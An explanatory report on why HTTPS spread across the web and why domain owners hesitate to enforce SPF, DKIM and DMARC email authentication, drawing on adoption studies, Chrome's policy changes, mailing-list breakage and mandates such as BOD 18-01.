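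Mirian and colleagues scanned a million sites in August 2017 and found HTTPS on 60% of the top 10,000 but only 45% of the rest. HTTPS use was closely associated with a site's host but hardly at all with its age. Among the less popular sites, 81% of Cloudflare's customers used HTTPS, compared with 24% of GoDaddy's. Cloudflare turned it on automatically at no charge, while GoDaddy charged extra for it on several plans.

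Server software made little difference either. Let's Encrypt's companion tool could set up HTTPS almost automatically on the two most common servers, Apache and Nginx, yet small sites that used them still lagged behind large ones in adopting HTTPS. Making setup easy for administrators was apparently less effective than having the hosting company turn on HTTPS for all its customers.

These are still correlations, since people who care about security may choose Cloudflare for that reason. OVH also turned HTTPS on automatically, but only 49% of its less popular sites had it, perhaps because the default applied to new sites. The evidence on price is somewhat more direct. Among less popular sites that changed their certificate authority, 29% moved to Let's Encrypt, compared with 8% of top sites, which is consistent with less popular sites being more sensitive to price.

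The share of page loads using HTTPS rose from 39% to over 80% in the four years after Let's Encrypt issued its first certificates (ISRG, 2019). A University of Michigan article, *How Let's Encrypt doubled the percentage of secure websites in four years* (2019), gives the project all the credit in its title and refers to websites, but the research paper it publicises reports that the share of page loads roughly doubled.

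Let's Encrypt's certificates can explain only a small part of that rise. By January 2019 it had more valid certificates in use than all other certificate authorities combined, but most belonged to sites with few visitors. In September 2019 its certificates secured only 3.7% of the full handshakes recorded by the test version of Firefox. Handshakes and page loads are different units, but the gap between that share and the overall rise is too large for the difference in units to matter much. Let's Encrypt may have had a larger indirect effect by making HTTPS normal and by giving browser makers a fair answer to complaints that certificates were too expensive.

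Let's Encrypt had a much greater direct effect on the number of sites using HTTPS. Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 sites that stayed among the top million from 2015 to 2019. The number without HTTPS fell from 62,142 to 20,362, a drop of 41,780. By 2019, 30,229 of the sites used Let's Encrypt. If all of these had come from plain HTTP, they would account for 72% of the drop, but some had moved from other certificate authorities, so the true share is lower.

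The timing also points to several causes. By January 2016 the number of sites without HTTPS had already fallen by 5,862, though only 330 of the sites used Let's Encrypt then. The largest fall, of 18,396, came between February 2017 and January 2018, just after the first browser warnings. This is consistent with the warnings having worked, but the number of sites using Let's Encrypt also rose by about 10,000 in the same period.

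Dividing the credit between free certificates and browser warnings may be impossible even in principle. Suppose a site would gain 2 from switching to HTTPS, and switching costs 10. Free certificates alone cut the cost to 5, which is still more than the gain. A warning that drives away 4 worth of visitors if the site stays on HTTP raises the gain from switching to 6, which is still less than the original cost. With both changes, the site gains 6 at a cost of 5, so it switches. Because the site needed both changes, no percentage split of the credit would mean anything.

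Google's search ranking signal has the least evidence. Google called it "a very lightweight signal", and Felt and colleagues say only that it encourages adoption in theory. Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues at Mozilla write in *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (2025) that it presumably helped. They list it with Let's Encrypt and the other causes but do not say which combination made the difference. Differences between sites support the case for free certificates and hosting defaults, but the evidence for the warnings and restricted features is mostly their timing.

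### The last few per cent

For more than a decade, Google has published the share of Chrome navigations that use HTTPS. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that this share rose from about 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then largely levelled off. Felt and colleagues predicted in 2017 that desktop browsing would be largely HTTPS within two years, which was about right. They made the prediction by extending the trend, so its accuracy does little to explain why HTTPS use grew.

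The largest part of the remaining HTTP traffic goes to private addresses. Millions of home routers use the address 192.168.0.1, for example, so it has no single owner for a CA to certify. Leaving out private sites raises the HTTPS share from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows. On Android and Mac, the share then exceeds 99%.

Some public sites also stayed on HTTP because they needed to reach devices at private addresses. A router maker might run a public setup page that sends commands to the router in a customer's home. The router uses HTTP, so a browser would block those commands as mixed content if the setup page used HTTPS. Chrome now lets such a page ask the user for permission to reach the local network, so the page no longer needs to stay on HTTP.

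HTTP requests are harder to notice when a site immediately redirects the visitor to its HTTPS version, as many sites do. The address bar then looks normal, but an attacker on the network could have intercepted the first request and sent the visitor somewhere else. A site can reduce this risk with HSTS, which tells the browser to use only HTTPS on future visits. HSTS protects the first visit only if the site is on a list that comes with the browser. That list had about 106,000 entries in early 2025.

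Kerschbaumer and colleagues analyzed Firefox data from more than 140 million users in January and February 2025. They found that 90.4% of page loads began as HTTPS, and that HSTS and other mechanisms upgraded another 1.7%. Another 5.5% of loads went to local addresses, and 2.4% went to other sites over plain HTTP. HTTPS use varied widely by country. It covered 98% of page loads in Denmark and 51% in Sudan, and averaged 72% across ten of the least developed countries.

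Offering extra protection as an option achieved little. Only about two million Firefox users turned on a mode that asks before loading an HTTP page, and about a third of them turned it off again. Chrome had offered a similar setting since 2022. Thompson and colleagues argued that, given the plateau, the risk would continue indefinitely unless Google did more, so they proposed turning the setting on for everyone.

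Google first tried this setting on a small percentage of users in Chrome 141, excluding private addresses. The median user saw less than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. The trial measured how often users were interrupted, and Google did not report how many attacks the setting prevented. Google was still right to check the frequency of warnings first, because people who see them constantly learn to click through them.

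In October 2025, Google announced that in a year Chrome would by default ask users before making an insecure HTTP connection, and it contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic. In April 2026 it was due to turn the setting on for the more than one billion users who had chosen Chrome's enhanced protection. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that the setting was the default for all users. It explained that the old "Not secure" label often went unnoticed, could not appear during a quick redirect, and came only after the connection had exposed the user's data.

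A user can still continue to the site or turn the setting off. Chrome does not repeat the prompt for a site unless the user has stayed away for at least two weeks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, reports that nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week, and that Chrome is the first browser to make this the default for everyone. High HTTPS adoption made this default possible. In 2015, when more than half of page loads still used plain HTTP, users would have seen the same prompt far more often.

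### A deadline from one company

Google used its control of the root store more directly on 3 December 2026. The Chrome security team announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that the browser will stop trusting CA keys of a common type, ECDSA P-256, from 15 March 2027. Any site whose certificate depends on such a key will need a new certificate from an authority that uses a different key type, or Chrome's users will see a full-page warning instead of the site.

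The test applies to the certificate authority's key, not the site's, so a site can fail even if its owner has configured everything correctly (Cyber Security News Report, *Chrome will distrust P-256 CA keys on March 15, 2027*, 2026). Google's own certificate authority is among those affected and now recommends that customers use a different chain. Let's Encrypt already uses a larger type of key.

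Google linked the decision to the "increased urgency" of moving to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers. The replacement certificates will not complete that move, because it also needs a new certificate format that Chrome's developers and the certificate authorities are still testing.

No standards body had to approve the date. The specifications that allow P-256 can stay as they are, because a certificate is useful only if browsers accept it. Google can also reach a very large number of sites through a few CAs. It has already contacted every CA with affected keys, and each can change the key that signs its customers' certificates.

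Automation makes the short deadline more realistic. Suppose an affected authority issues 90-day certificates and switches to a new key by 15 December 2026. Every certificate signed with the old key will expire by 15 March 2027, and sites that renew automatically will meet the deadline without their owners doing anything. In 2014, when most owners bought certificates for a year or more and installed them by hand, the same deadline would have caused far more disruption. The announcement shows that a gatekeeper can set a deadline, but it won't be clear until March whether sites meet it and whether Google enforces it on time.

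The problem with this power is that the people it harms have no say in how it is used. Google makes the browser, operates a certificate authority and runs a search engine that ranks the sites concerned. A small shop that loses visitors to a full-page warning cannot overrule the Chrome security team.

Mistakes in the move to HTTPS would affect people who have no part in the decision. *Rigorous statistical analysis of HTTPS reachability* (Michaelson, Roughan and colleagues, 2017) used more than three million measurements to show that HTTPS connections worked measurably worse for some users, and warned that technical obstacles might lock some people out of the web. Kerschbaumer and colleagues oppose blocking all HTTP traffic because it would cut off access to old sites that nobody is likely to update. The Firefox figures suggest that people in poorer countries will see Chrome's new prompt more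 often than people in Denmark.

One reply is that a browser maker cannot avoid deciding whom to trust. Any authority in the root store can normally issue a certificate for any domain, so a single careless one endangers every site. Leaving a doubtful authority or key in the store is also a decision, and users bear the risk. This is a good argument for letting browser makers remove keys, but it does not explain why the affected parties should have no say in the timing.

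Competition restrains Chrome somewhat, since people who dislike its warnings can use another browser. That helps visitors more than site owners, who cannot choose their visitors' browsers. Certificate authorities and browser makers also agree on common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary consortium, but ordinary site owners are not members.

A better defence is the way Google introduced the HTTP prompt. It gave a year's notice, published the adoption figures, tested the change on a small group, exempted private addresses and let users switch the prompt off. Critics could check the reasoning and object before the change took effect. But Google chose these safeguards itself and can leave them out next time. For P-256 it gave 102 days' notice, and in its announcement it did not estimate how many sites will need new certificates or describe any specific weakness in the keys. A site owner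 who thinks the deadline is unreasonable has little evidence to argue with and can appeal only to Google.

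## Email authentication: how SPF, DKIM and DMARC work and why domains hesitate to enforce them

Email authentication can break in transit, unlike a website's certificate, which stays valid whatever happens between the site and the visitor. A genuine message can fail the same checks as a forgery because someone forwarded it or a mailing list added a line at the bottom. A company that asks mailbox providers to reject messages that fail may therefore lose some of its own mail.

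### Two sender addresses

An email has two sender addresses, much as a letter can have one address on the envelope and another on the letterhead. The sending mail server gives the receiving server the envelope address before it sends the message, and notices about failed delivery go to that address. The message itself contains a "From" line with the address that the reader sees. The two addresses often differ for good reasons. For example, a newsletter company may put its own address on the envelope, so that it receives the failure notices, and its client's address in the From line.

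SMTP, the protocol that mail servers use to pass messages along, dates from 1982. It has no built-in way to check either of the sender addresses a message carries, so a forger can enter any address they want. Hu, Peng and Wang report in *Towards Understanding the Adoption of Anti-Spoofing Protocols in Email Systems* that they sent themselves a message that appeared to come from the US immigration service, and it reached their Yahoo inbox without a warning.

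### What each standard checks

An SPF list of permitted servers is a short record in the domain name system (DNS). An invented museum might publish this one:

`v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 include:newsletter.example -all`

The SPF record permits one server by its numeric address, adds every server that newsletter.example permits, and excludes all others. The receiving server looks up the record for the domain in the envelope address and checks whether the connecting server is on the list. SPF does not check the From line, so a forger who owns attacker.example can publish an SPF record for that domain, use the domain in the envelope address, write the museum's address in the From line, and still pass.

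With DKIM, the sending server computes a short fingerprint of the message's text and some of its header lines, then signs it with a private key. The signature includes the name of the signing domain, and the receiver verifies it with that domain's public key, which is published in DNS. Any substantive change to the signed parts makes verification fail. But a forger can sign a message with their own domain, so a valid signature alone doesn't show that the apparent sender is genuine. A missing signature doesn't prove forgery either, since legitimate mail can be unsigned.

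DMARC connects both checks to the address that the reader sees. The museum's record might be:

`v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@museum.example`

A receiver that takes part in DMARC then does the following:

1. It takes the domain from the From line and looks for a DMARC record.
2. It runs SPF and DKIM, and notes which domain each one verified.
3. It compares those domains with the one in the From line. They are aligned if they belong to the same organisation or, where the owner has asked for strict alignment, if they are identical.
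4. It passes the message if at least one verified domain is aligned.
5. If none is, it consults the owner's policy, which may be none, quarantine or reject, and decides what to do.
6. It sends the owner regular reports, ideally once a day, on the mail that used the domain.

The receiver can ignore the policy and need not send reports. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, also point out that a pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised its use. DMARC does not stop a forger who registers a similar-looking domain or writes "The Museum" as the display name in front of an unrelated address.

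### One message by different routes

Suppose Ana, a curator at the museum, emails Ben. Her message leaves from 192.0.2.10 with a DKIM signature for museum.example. If it goes straight to Ben's mailbox provider, SPF and DKIM both pass for the domain in the From line.

Now suppose Ben gave Ana an address at his old university, which forwards his mail to the mailbox he uses. The envelope address still belongs to the museum, but the connecting server belongs to the university and is not on the museum's list, so SPF fails. The university has not altered the message, so the DKIM signature is still valid and DMARC passes. Without DKIM, the message would have failed DMARC, and the museum, through its own policy, would have been asking Ben's provider to reject it.

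Receivers may refuse a message even if it has a DKIM signature. Some check SPF before the sending server transmits the message, and the `-all` at the end of the museum's SPF record can lead them to refuse it at that point. Herr and Levine warn that these refusals never appear in DMARC reports, because the receiver has not yet seen the From line. The museum could therefore lose mail without learning of it from the reports it relies on.

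A mailing list causes more trouble. Ana posts to a list for curators, and the list's software sends a copy to each subscriber, including Ben. The software puts the list's address on the envelope, adds "[Curators]" to the subject and attaches a footer with an unsubscribe link. SPF now passes, but for the list's domain instead of the museum's. The museum's signature fails because the text has changed. The list can add its own valid signature, but that is also for the list's domain.

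| Route | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent directly | Passes for the museum | Passes for the museum | Passes |
| Forwarded by the university | Fails | Passes for the museum | Passes |
| Altered by the mailing list | Passes for the list | Museum's signature fails; list's own passes | Fails |
| Forged | Passes for the forger | Passes for the forger | Fails |

To Ben's provider, the list's copy looks much like a forgery because the museum's name is in the From line but the valid credentials belong to someone else. The museum's broken signature does not help the provider tell the difference, since a forger could include one too.

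If the provider rejects the message because of the policy that Ana's employer published, Ben misses Ana's post. He may also lose his subscription if this keeps happening, because list software often treats repeated rejections as a sign that an address no longer works, and removes it.

### Yahoo, AOL and the mailing lists

An enforcing policy suits a domain that a bank uses only to send statements. In April 2014 Yahoo published one (p=reject) for yahoo.com, the domain its public email users had in their addresses, and AOL did the same for aol.com later that month. Both companies were trying to stop spam forged in their users' names. But their users also posted to mailing lists, and providers that followed the new policies rejected the copies the lists sent out. Some lists then began to remove subscribers who used neither Yahoo nor AOL, because their providers had rejected these posts.

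List operators had to adapt to a decision they had no part in. Herr and Levine report that mailing list software has since adopted workarounds that change the From line. Some lists replace the author's address with their own. Others turn bob@example.com into something like bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. The domain in the From line then belongs to the list, so DMARC passes, but readers no longer see the author's real address there. Herr and Levine call these workarounds "far from ideal" and say list operators now treat them as a fact of life.

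Yahoo and AOL could enforce DMARC quickly because other people did much of the work of fixing what enforcement broke. A small mailing list needed its mail delivered and could not persuade either company to withdraw its policy. Like firms that switch standards too eagerly, the two companies had little reason to consider the losses of those who had to follow.

### ARC and DKIM2

Engineers have spent a decade looking for a way to let lists alter messages without changing the From line. The best-known attempt is the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), which the IETF published as an experiment in 2019. With ARC, the curators' list checks Ana's message before changing it, adds the results to the header and signs them. If the message then fails DMARC at Ben's provider, the provider can see that it passed when it reached the list, and can deliver it.

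But a spammer can write and sign the same statement. The signature shows who made the statement but not whether it is true, so Ben's provider has to know which signers to trust. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) reports that attempts to build an internet-wide reputation system for signers failed. Providers instead kept lists of intermediaries they trusted, which helped in particular relationships but could not cover the huge and changing number of forwarders. ARC also did not record what an intermediary had changed, so a receiver could not tell whether a list had added a footer or replaced the entire message. ARC's early successes came inside single organisations, whose servers already had reason to trust one another.

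Adams and Levine asked the IETF in April 2026 to reclassify ARC as "Historic", its label for specifications it has retired. The DMARC working group made this its only remaining task, writing in its charter, on the IETF's *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc)* page, that ARC had "neither noteworthy uptake nor sufficient impact". Seth Blank, one of ARC's designers and then a chair of the group, had objected early in the year that ARC was clearly in use and valuable, and that the group should first get data from mailbox providers. In February, Blank wrote in *Proposed Recharter to Conclude the ARC Experiment* of being more comfortable with retiring ARC after hearing from the developers of its intended successor. Members were still debating this on the IETF mailing list in August, with a November deadline for requesting the change.

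The successor is DKIM2. Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2025) published the first draft, *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, in August 2025, and the November 2026 version from Clayton and colleagues is still a work in progress. Under DKIM2, the curators' list would attach instructions, called a recipe, for undoing its changes. Ben's provider would follow the recipe to remove the footer and subject tag, recover Ana's original text and check the museum's signature on it.

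Each system that forwards the message also adds a signature covering the envelope addresses it uses. This helps receivers detect replay, in which a spammer obtains one validly signed message and resends it to huge numbers of people. Under the original DKIM, every resent copy still has a valid signature.

A recipe cannot show that a change was harmless. A dishonest intermediary could replace Ana's text with a fake invoice and supply accurate instructions for reversing the change. The provider could at least compare the two versions, rather than trust an unknown signer's account of what it had received. Clayton and colleagues still expect receivers to consider the reputation of systems that make changes, so DKIM2 reduces ARC's main problem but does not remove it.

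Adoption will again depend on two sides, because recipes are useful only if mailing lists write them and receivers read them. It helps that DKIM2 uses the same keys in the same DNS locations as DKIM, and that its developers work at the mailbox providers Yahoo, Google and Fastmail. But list operators already have a workaround that gets their mail delivered, so they have little reason to hurry unless the large providers give them an incentive.

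### What the revised DMARC changes

The IETF published a new version of DMARC on 20 May 2026 in three documents, one describing the protocol and two describing its reports. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) explains that the revision also puts DMARC on the IETF's standards track. The 2015 version had only informational status, so the largest mailbox providers used DMARC for years before it became even a Proposed Standard.

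One of several technical changes is how receivers decide whether two domains belong to the same organisation. They used to consult the Public Suffix List, a catalogue of endings such as .com and .co.uk under which unrelated people can register names. They now search DNS instead. For mail from a.mail.example.com, a receiver looks for a DMARC record at that name, then at mail.example.com, example.com and .com. Unless a record contains a tag that marks the boundary, the receiver treats the shortest name with a record as the organisation's domain.

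Domain owners can also set a separate policy for subdomains that do not exist. A forger who cannot use museum.example might invent tickets.museum.example, and the museum can ask receivers to reject mail from invented subdomains without risking the loss of its own mail.

The revision drops a tag that let domain owners apply a policy to a percentage of failing messages. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues had advised against using the tag in *From Matrix to Metrics*, because if an owner set quarantine at 50%, an attacker could get around the policy by sending more mail. The revision replaces the tag with a test setting that asks receivers not to apply the published policy yet. Reports continue as usual, and systems that rewrite From lines can still do so, which lets the owner see how much mail would fail afterwards.

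According to Herr and Levine, domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish a p=reject policy. An owner who wants to do so anyway should first use p=none for at least a month, then p=quarantine for an equally long period, and compare the results. Any domain with p=reject must use DKIM as well as SPF. Receivers must not reject a message solely because of the policy. If they know nothing else about the message, they must quarantine it instead.

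Receivers that follow these rules would deliver the copies of Ana's post, though perhaps to the spam folder. Herr and Levine doubt that many will. Few receivers make allowances for forwarded or list mail, they write, and "it is unlikely that any advice in this document will change that". A domain owner who publishes "reject" therefore has to prepare for receivers to refuse such mail outright, contrary to the specification.

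Länge and colleagues instead recommend that every domain work towards p=reject with reports turned on. They rate DMARC settings by how well each setting protects recipients from forgery and whether it gives the domain owner reports. Their ratings assume that receivers follow the published policy, and don't count genuine mail lost after the initial setup. The recommendation is therefore sound for a domain that sends only invoices, but a university with hundreds of staff on mailing lists has good reason to prefer Herr and Levine's advice.

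### Forgotten senders and faulty records

An organisation can lose mail even when no forwarder or mailing list is involved, because it does not know everyone who sends in its name. The museum may use one company for tickets, another for its newsletter and a third for payroll. If nobody has told the ticket company to sign as museum.example, its confirmations fail DMARC just as forgeries do. One university administrator told Hu and co-authors that departments bought services such as marketing tools without telling the central IT staff. The administrator said that many colleagues did not have time to find them all.

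DMARC's reports exist partly for this reason. An owner can start with p=none, look for unfamiliar servers in the reports, and work out which belong to suppliers and which to forgers. Herr and Levine say this may take many months, depending on how often the organisation sends mail. A service the museum uses only for its annual donor appeal might not show up until the appeal goes out. The reports are also in a format meant for software, so the owner needs a tool or a paid service to read them.

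Adding every supplier to the SPF record can also exceed SPF's limit of ten DNS lookups per check, which exists to stop records from being used to overload other people's servers. Every `include` counts as one lookup, and so does each lookup inside the included record. Suppose the museum's mail host needs four lookups, its newsletter company three, and its ticket and payroll companies two each. The museum's record then needs 11 lookups, although it names only four companies.

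Such a record may work most of the time, because the receiver stops checking once it finds the sending server. Mail from the host at the start of the record passes, but mail from the payroll company at the end may produce an error. A supplier can also push a customer over the limit by adding an `include` to its own record, even if the customer changes nothing.

*Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2023) examined SPF use across some 12.8 million domains in the first five months of 2023. It found errors in 2.9% of the SPF records, affecting 211,018 domains. The most common error, accounting for 43% of the total, was a reference to another domain's SPF record that the software could not find. In about two-fifths of those cases the other domain did not exist, so an attacker who registered it might be able to authorise their own servers. Exceeding the lookup limit accounted for 23%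 of errors and faulty syntax for 18%, including records with "ipv4" where SPF requires "ip4".

Customers who follow instructions can still end up with a broken SPF record. The hosting company Bluehost recommended one that needed 14 lookups. About 80% of the domains that relied on an included record that exceeded the lookup limit by itself had used Bluehost's.

SPF records that permit too many addresses are much more common than records with errors. Of the domains, 34.7% permitted over 100,000 IP addresses to send their mail, mostly because they included the records of large providers with many customers. Thirty-nine domains explicitly permitted the entire internet. Permitting so many addresses also weakens DMARC, because a message needs to pass only one of the two checks, SPF or DKIM. If a forger can send from one of those addresses with the museum's domain on the envelope, SPF passes, the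 domain is aligned, and p=reject does not apply.

Telling domain owners about their mistakes achieved little. Czybik and colleagues sent 111,951 emails about all types of error except missing records. Two weeks later, the errors they had reported had fallen by 3.6%, but their figures imply that missing-record errors, which they had not reported, fell by 2.9% anyway. The comparison is imperfect, since a missing record can reappear without the domain owner doing anything, but the emails may have fixed fewer than one error in a hundred. Lookup-limit errors fell least, by 1.6%. Correcting a typo takes a minute, whereas getting under the limit may mean persuading a supplier to change its own record or dropping that supplier.

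### Who bears the risk

In a 2018 study, Hu and colleagues contacted the administrators of 4,000 popular domains to ask why they held back. Nine agreed to take part, two in interviews and seven in writing. Their answers show how some people who ran mail systems thought about the decision, but there were too few volunteers to show how common each reason was.

One administrator feared that domain owners might forget something and have their own mail rejected. Another, who ran a department's mail at a university, had not set up the standards because too few others had, which is an example of the critical mass problem. Some administrators had to ask another team or company to change their DNS records. Administrators also disagreed about how much work the standards required, perhaps because their organisations differed. One at a payment company thought people overestimated the difficulty of DKIM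 and DMARC, while the one who described the unknown marketing tools thought strict enforcement was a large job.

The clearest answer came from a university administrator, who explained that a mail provider wants others to publish SPF records so that it can check the mail its users receive, but has little reason to publish one itself. The participants' systems fit this description. Of the eight that Hu and colleagues could examine, seven ran all three checks on incoming mail, but only three published both SPF and DMARC records for the mail they sent.

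Later research puts more weight on a lack of knowledge. Länge and colleagues cite studies that found misconceptions about correct settings. Their own daily scans of 100,000 popular domains over eight months showed owners moving to stronger settings, though owners still seemed confused about some of them. For example, an owner can publish p=reject for the main domain but leave its subdomains on none, which lets a forger use an invented subdomain. But scans can't show whether an owner who stays on p=none has never heard of the alternatives or has read the reports and decided that enforcement is too risky.

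A hypothetical example shows why a well-informed domain owner might choose not to enforce DMARC. Suppose a company sends a million genuine messages a year and 0.2% of them fail DMARC. With p=reject it could lose 2,000 messages, which would cost it $10,000 if each lost message cost $5 in missed business and complaints. Suppose also that the policy would save strangers $50,000 in fraud losses, but would save the company only $5,000, through fewer complaints and a better reputation. Enforcement would leave the company $5,000 worse off, even though the company and the public together would gain $45,000.

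The result depends on the type of domain. A bank that refunds its customers might bear $30,000 of the losses from the same fraud, so enforcement would save it three times what it cost. A domain that sends no mail has no genuine messages to lose, so even a small benefit justifies the strictest policy. Czybik and colleagues found about 202,000 domains that had no server for incoming mail and an SPF record that permitted nobody to send.

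For the company in the example, p=none is the most attractive choice. It takes almost no effort to set up, and the company receives the reports and loses no mail. It also satisfies the rules that Google, Yahoo and Microsoft have since introduced for bulk senders, which require a DMARC record but not an enforcing policy.

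## What happened when email authentication was made compulsory

The US government and the largest mailbox providers have both made DMARC compulsory, but they set different minimums. In 2017 the government gave federal agencies a year to publish p=reject, the strictest policy. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring a DMARC record from anyone who sends bulk mail to their users, and Microsoft followed in 2025. All three companies accept p=none.

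### The order to federal agencies

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued Binding Operational Directive 18-01 on 16 October 2017. According to *BOD 18-01*, the page on the directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, agencies had 30 days to send DHS a plan and then had to report regularly on their progress until they finished. Within 90 days, every domain an agency had registered needed an SPF record and a DMARC record with at least p=none and an address for reports. Within a year, each domain needed p=reject for all failing mail, with no weaker policy for any subdomain.

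DHS scanned the domains itself to check progress, but the directive set no fine. In eWeek's *US Gov't Outpacing Enterprises in Adopting DMARC Email Security Policy* (2018), Patrick Peterson of the security firm Agari said an agency that missed the deadline could still comply by giving DHS a written plan.

Agari's *Twenty-Five Percent of Email "From" U.S. Federal Agencies is Fraudulent or High-Risk* (2017) found that 82% of federal domains had no DMARC record and only 9% had an enforcing policy. By the deadline a year later, 851 of the 1,144 domains Agari tracked, or 74%, had a p=reject policy, according to Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018).

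Two other firms reported lower figures. Proofpoint's *Federal DMARC Adoption Rates Increase Significantly to Address BOD 18-01 Deadline* (2018) put compliance at 60.5% of 1,311 domains, counting a domain as compliant only if it also had SPF. Valimail's *Half of Federal Agencies On Track With DHS Email Requirement* (2018) found 655 of 1,315 domains compliant a week before the deadline. Some of the gap comes from differences in the lists of domains. Agari's 851 domains would be 65% of Proofpoint's longer list, close to the 62% that Proofpoint found at p=reject.

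Many of these successes were easy. According to SecurityWeek's *Many Federal Agencies Fail to Meet DMARC Implementation Deadline* (2018), Valimail found that 63% of compliant domains were not used for email, so their owners could publish p=reject without risking genuine mail. Of the 278 domains that Agari found with no record or with p=none, only 28 sent no mail. If Valimail's 63% also holds for Agari's 851 compliant domains, about 95% of the domains that sent no mail had reached p=reject, but only about 56% of those that sent mail. This estimate is rough because it combines two firms' data, but 56% is a better guide than 74% to what the directive achieved where enforcement was difficult.

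The directive exempted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Agari's list included 64 domains belonging to the Defense Department, the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Director of National Intelligence. None had p=reject, and 60 had no DMARC record. Of the other domains, 79% had p=reject. The exempt bodies may have been slower for other reasons, since about one federal domain in eleven had an enforcing policy even before the directive. But a difference of 79 percentage points is hard to explain without the directive.

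Mellafe (2026), in *The Coverage Gap*, reports that DMARC adoption among the agencies passed 91% within eighteen months and eventually 99%. These later figures are less reliable because Mellafe does not state which policies count as adoption, and elsewhere uses the same 99% for the share of agencies that publish a contact for reporting security flaws, a different requirement. Mellafe also describes a milder approach in the Netherlands, where central-government IT projects must use listed standards, including DMARC, or explain publicly why they do not. Reported adoption there exceeds 95%.

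The directive did not require DKIM, so an agency could meet the p=reject requirement with SPF alone and lose genuine messages whenever someone forwarded them. It also did not require agencies to check the mail they received.

### The rules for bulk senders

Google and Yahoo announced their rules in October 2023. Google's *Email sender guidelines* have applied since 1 February 2024 to anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders must set up both SPF and DKIM, and the domain used for at least one of them must match the domain in the From line. They also need a DMARC record, but its policy "can be set to none".

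Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says that mail from all of a domain's subdomains counts toward the bulk-sender threshold, and that a domain that reaches it once is a bulk sender permanently. The FAQ lists delay, rejection or the spam folder as penalties for mail that lacks SPF or DKIM, but for a missing DMARC record it lists only the loss of Google's help with delivery problems. Google also has an error code for slowing down mail from domains without a DMARC record, but the FAQ lists no code for rejecting that mail permanently. Google began to enforce its rules more strictly in November 2025.

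On 5 May 2025, Microsoft started rejecting bulk mail that broke its rules, according to *Google's November 2025 DMARC Crackdown* by IRONSCALES. Länge and colleagues note that Microsoft recommends p=reject, while Google and Yahoo describe p=none as sufficient to begin with. None of the three has set a deadline for senders to move beyond p=none.

| | BOD 18-01 | Google and Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
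| Applies to | US federal civilian agencies | Senders of 5,000 or more messages a day | High-volume senders |
| Key date | p=reject by October 2018 | February 2024 | May 2025 |
| Minimum policy | p=reject | p=none | p=none |
| Address for reports | Required | Recommended | Recommended |
| Pressure to comply | Progress reports and DHS scans | At Google, from loss of support to rejected mail | Rejected mail |

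Outsiders cannot measure compliance with these rules directly because they cannot see which domains send 5,000 messages a day to Gmail. They can scan the records that popular domains publish, but those scans include many domains that the rules do not cover. The scans also cannot show how much unauthenticated mail the SPF and DKIM requirements have stopped, and stopping that mail may be the rules' main benefit.

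### Eight months of daily scans

Länge and colleagues scanned 100,000 popular domains daily from April to December 2025. Their ratings combine a number for protection with a letter for reports. The table shows how the valid records were distributed at the start.

| Level | What the record asks receivers to do | A: no report address | B: report address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, for the main domain or its subdomains | 15.5% | 35.7% |
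| 2 | Quarantine only a percentage of failing mail | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 3 | Quarantine, at least, all failing mail | 3.3% | 17.0% |
| 4 | Reject all failing mail | 2.9% | 23.8% |

Subdomains inherit the main policy unless the owner sets a different one, so a record with p=reject for the main domain belongs at level 1 only if it explicitly sets the subdomain policy to none. A count based only on the main policy would have included 16.1% of all the domains as protected by p=reject, but only 13.1% were at 4B, the configuration that Länge and colleagues recommend.

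At the start, 55.0% of the domains had a valid record. By December, the share with any record, valid or not, had risen by 2.8 percentage points, and the share at 4B from 13.1% to 14.8%. About 89% of domains changed nothing, though that includes most of the 42% that started without a record.

Länge and colleagues saw a steady rise with no sharp jump, even though Microsoft began rejecting mail in May and Google tightened its enforcement in November. Popular domains that send bulk mail may already have published records for Gmail in 2024, in which case Microsoft's rule required nothing new of them.

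Of the 4,069 domains that published their first valid record during the study, 63% started at level 1 (p=none), and about half of those asked for reports. Owners at 1B typically moved to 4B, either directly or through 3B.

### Do domains move past p=none?

There is a good case for letting senders start with p=none, because the reports can reveal forgotten suppliers. Both CISA and Länge and colleagues recommend starting this way. CISA adds that p=none is temporary and is meaningful only if the owner receives reports.

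Some owners do use p=none as a first step. In April 2025, 19,625 domains were at 1B. By December, 11% of them had moved to enforcement, 1,257 to 3B and 968 to 4B. If the same share of the remaining domains moved every eight months, half would reach enforcement in a little less than four years. It would probably take longer, because the owners who find enforcement easiest tend to move first. The study does not show how long these domains had been at p=none before April.

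Owners who did not ask for reports moved to enforcement much less often. Of the 8,508 domains at 1A, only 271, about 3%, followed the paths to enforcement that Länge and colleagues list. The true figure is somewhat higher because the list leaves out rare paths. The only advantage Länge and colleagues see in a 1A record is that it may satisfy the mailbox providers' rules. This is a clear case of nominal compliance, because the record neither protects recipients nor gives the owner any information.

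Even owners who take email seriously can get stuck. Sean Kamath, who runs mail servers for family members, wrote in a comment on *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) that Google and Microsoft already treated the family's mail as suspicious. Kamath had considered a quarantine policy but feared it would make matters worse, and had no time to process the reports that might have shown whether it would.

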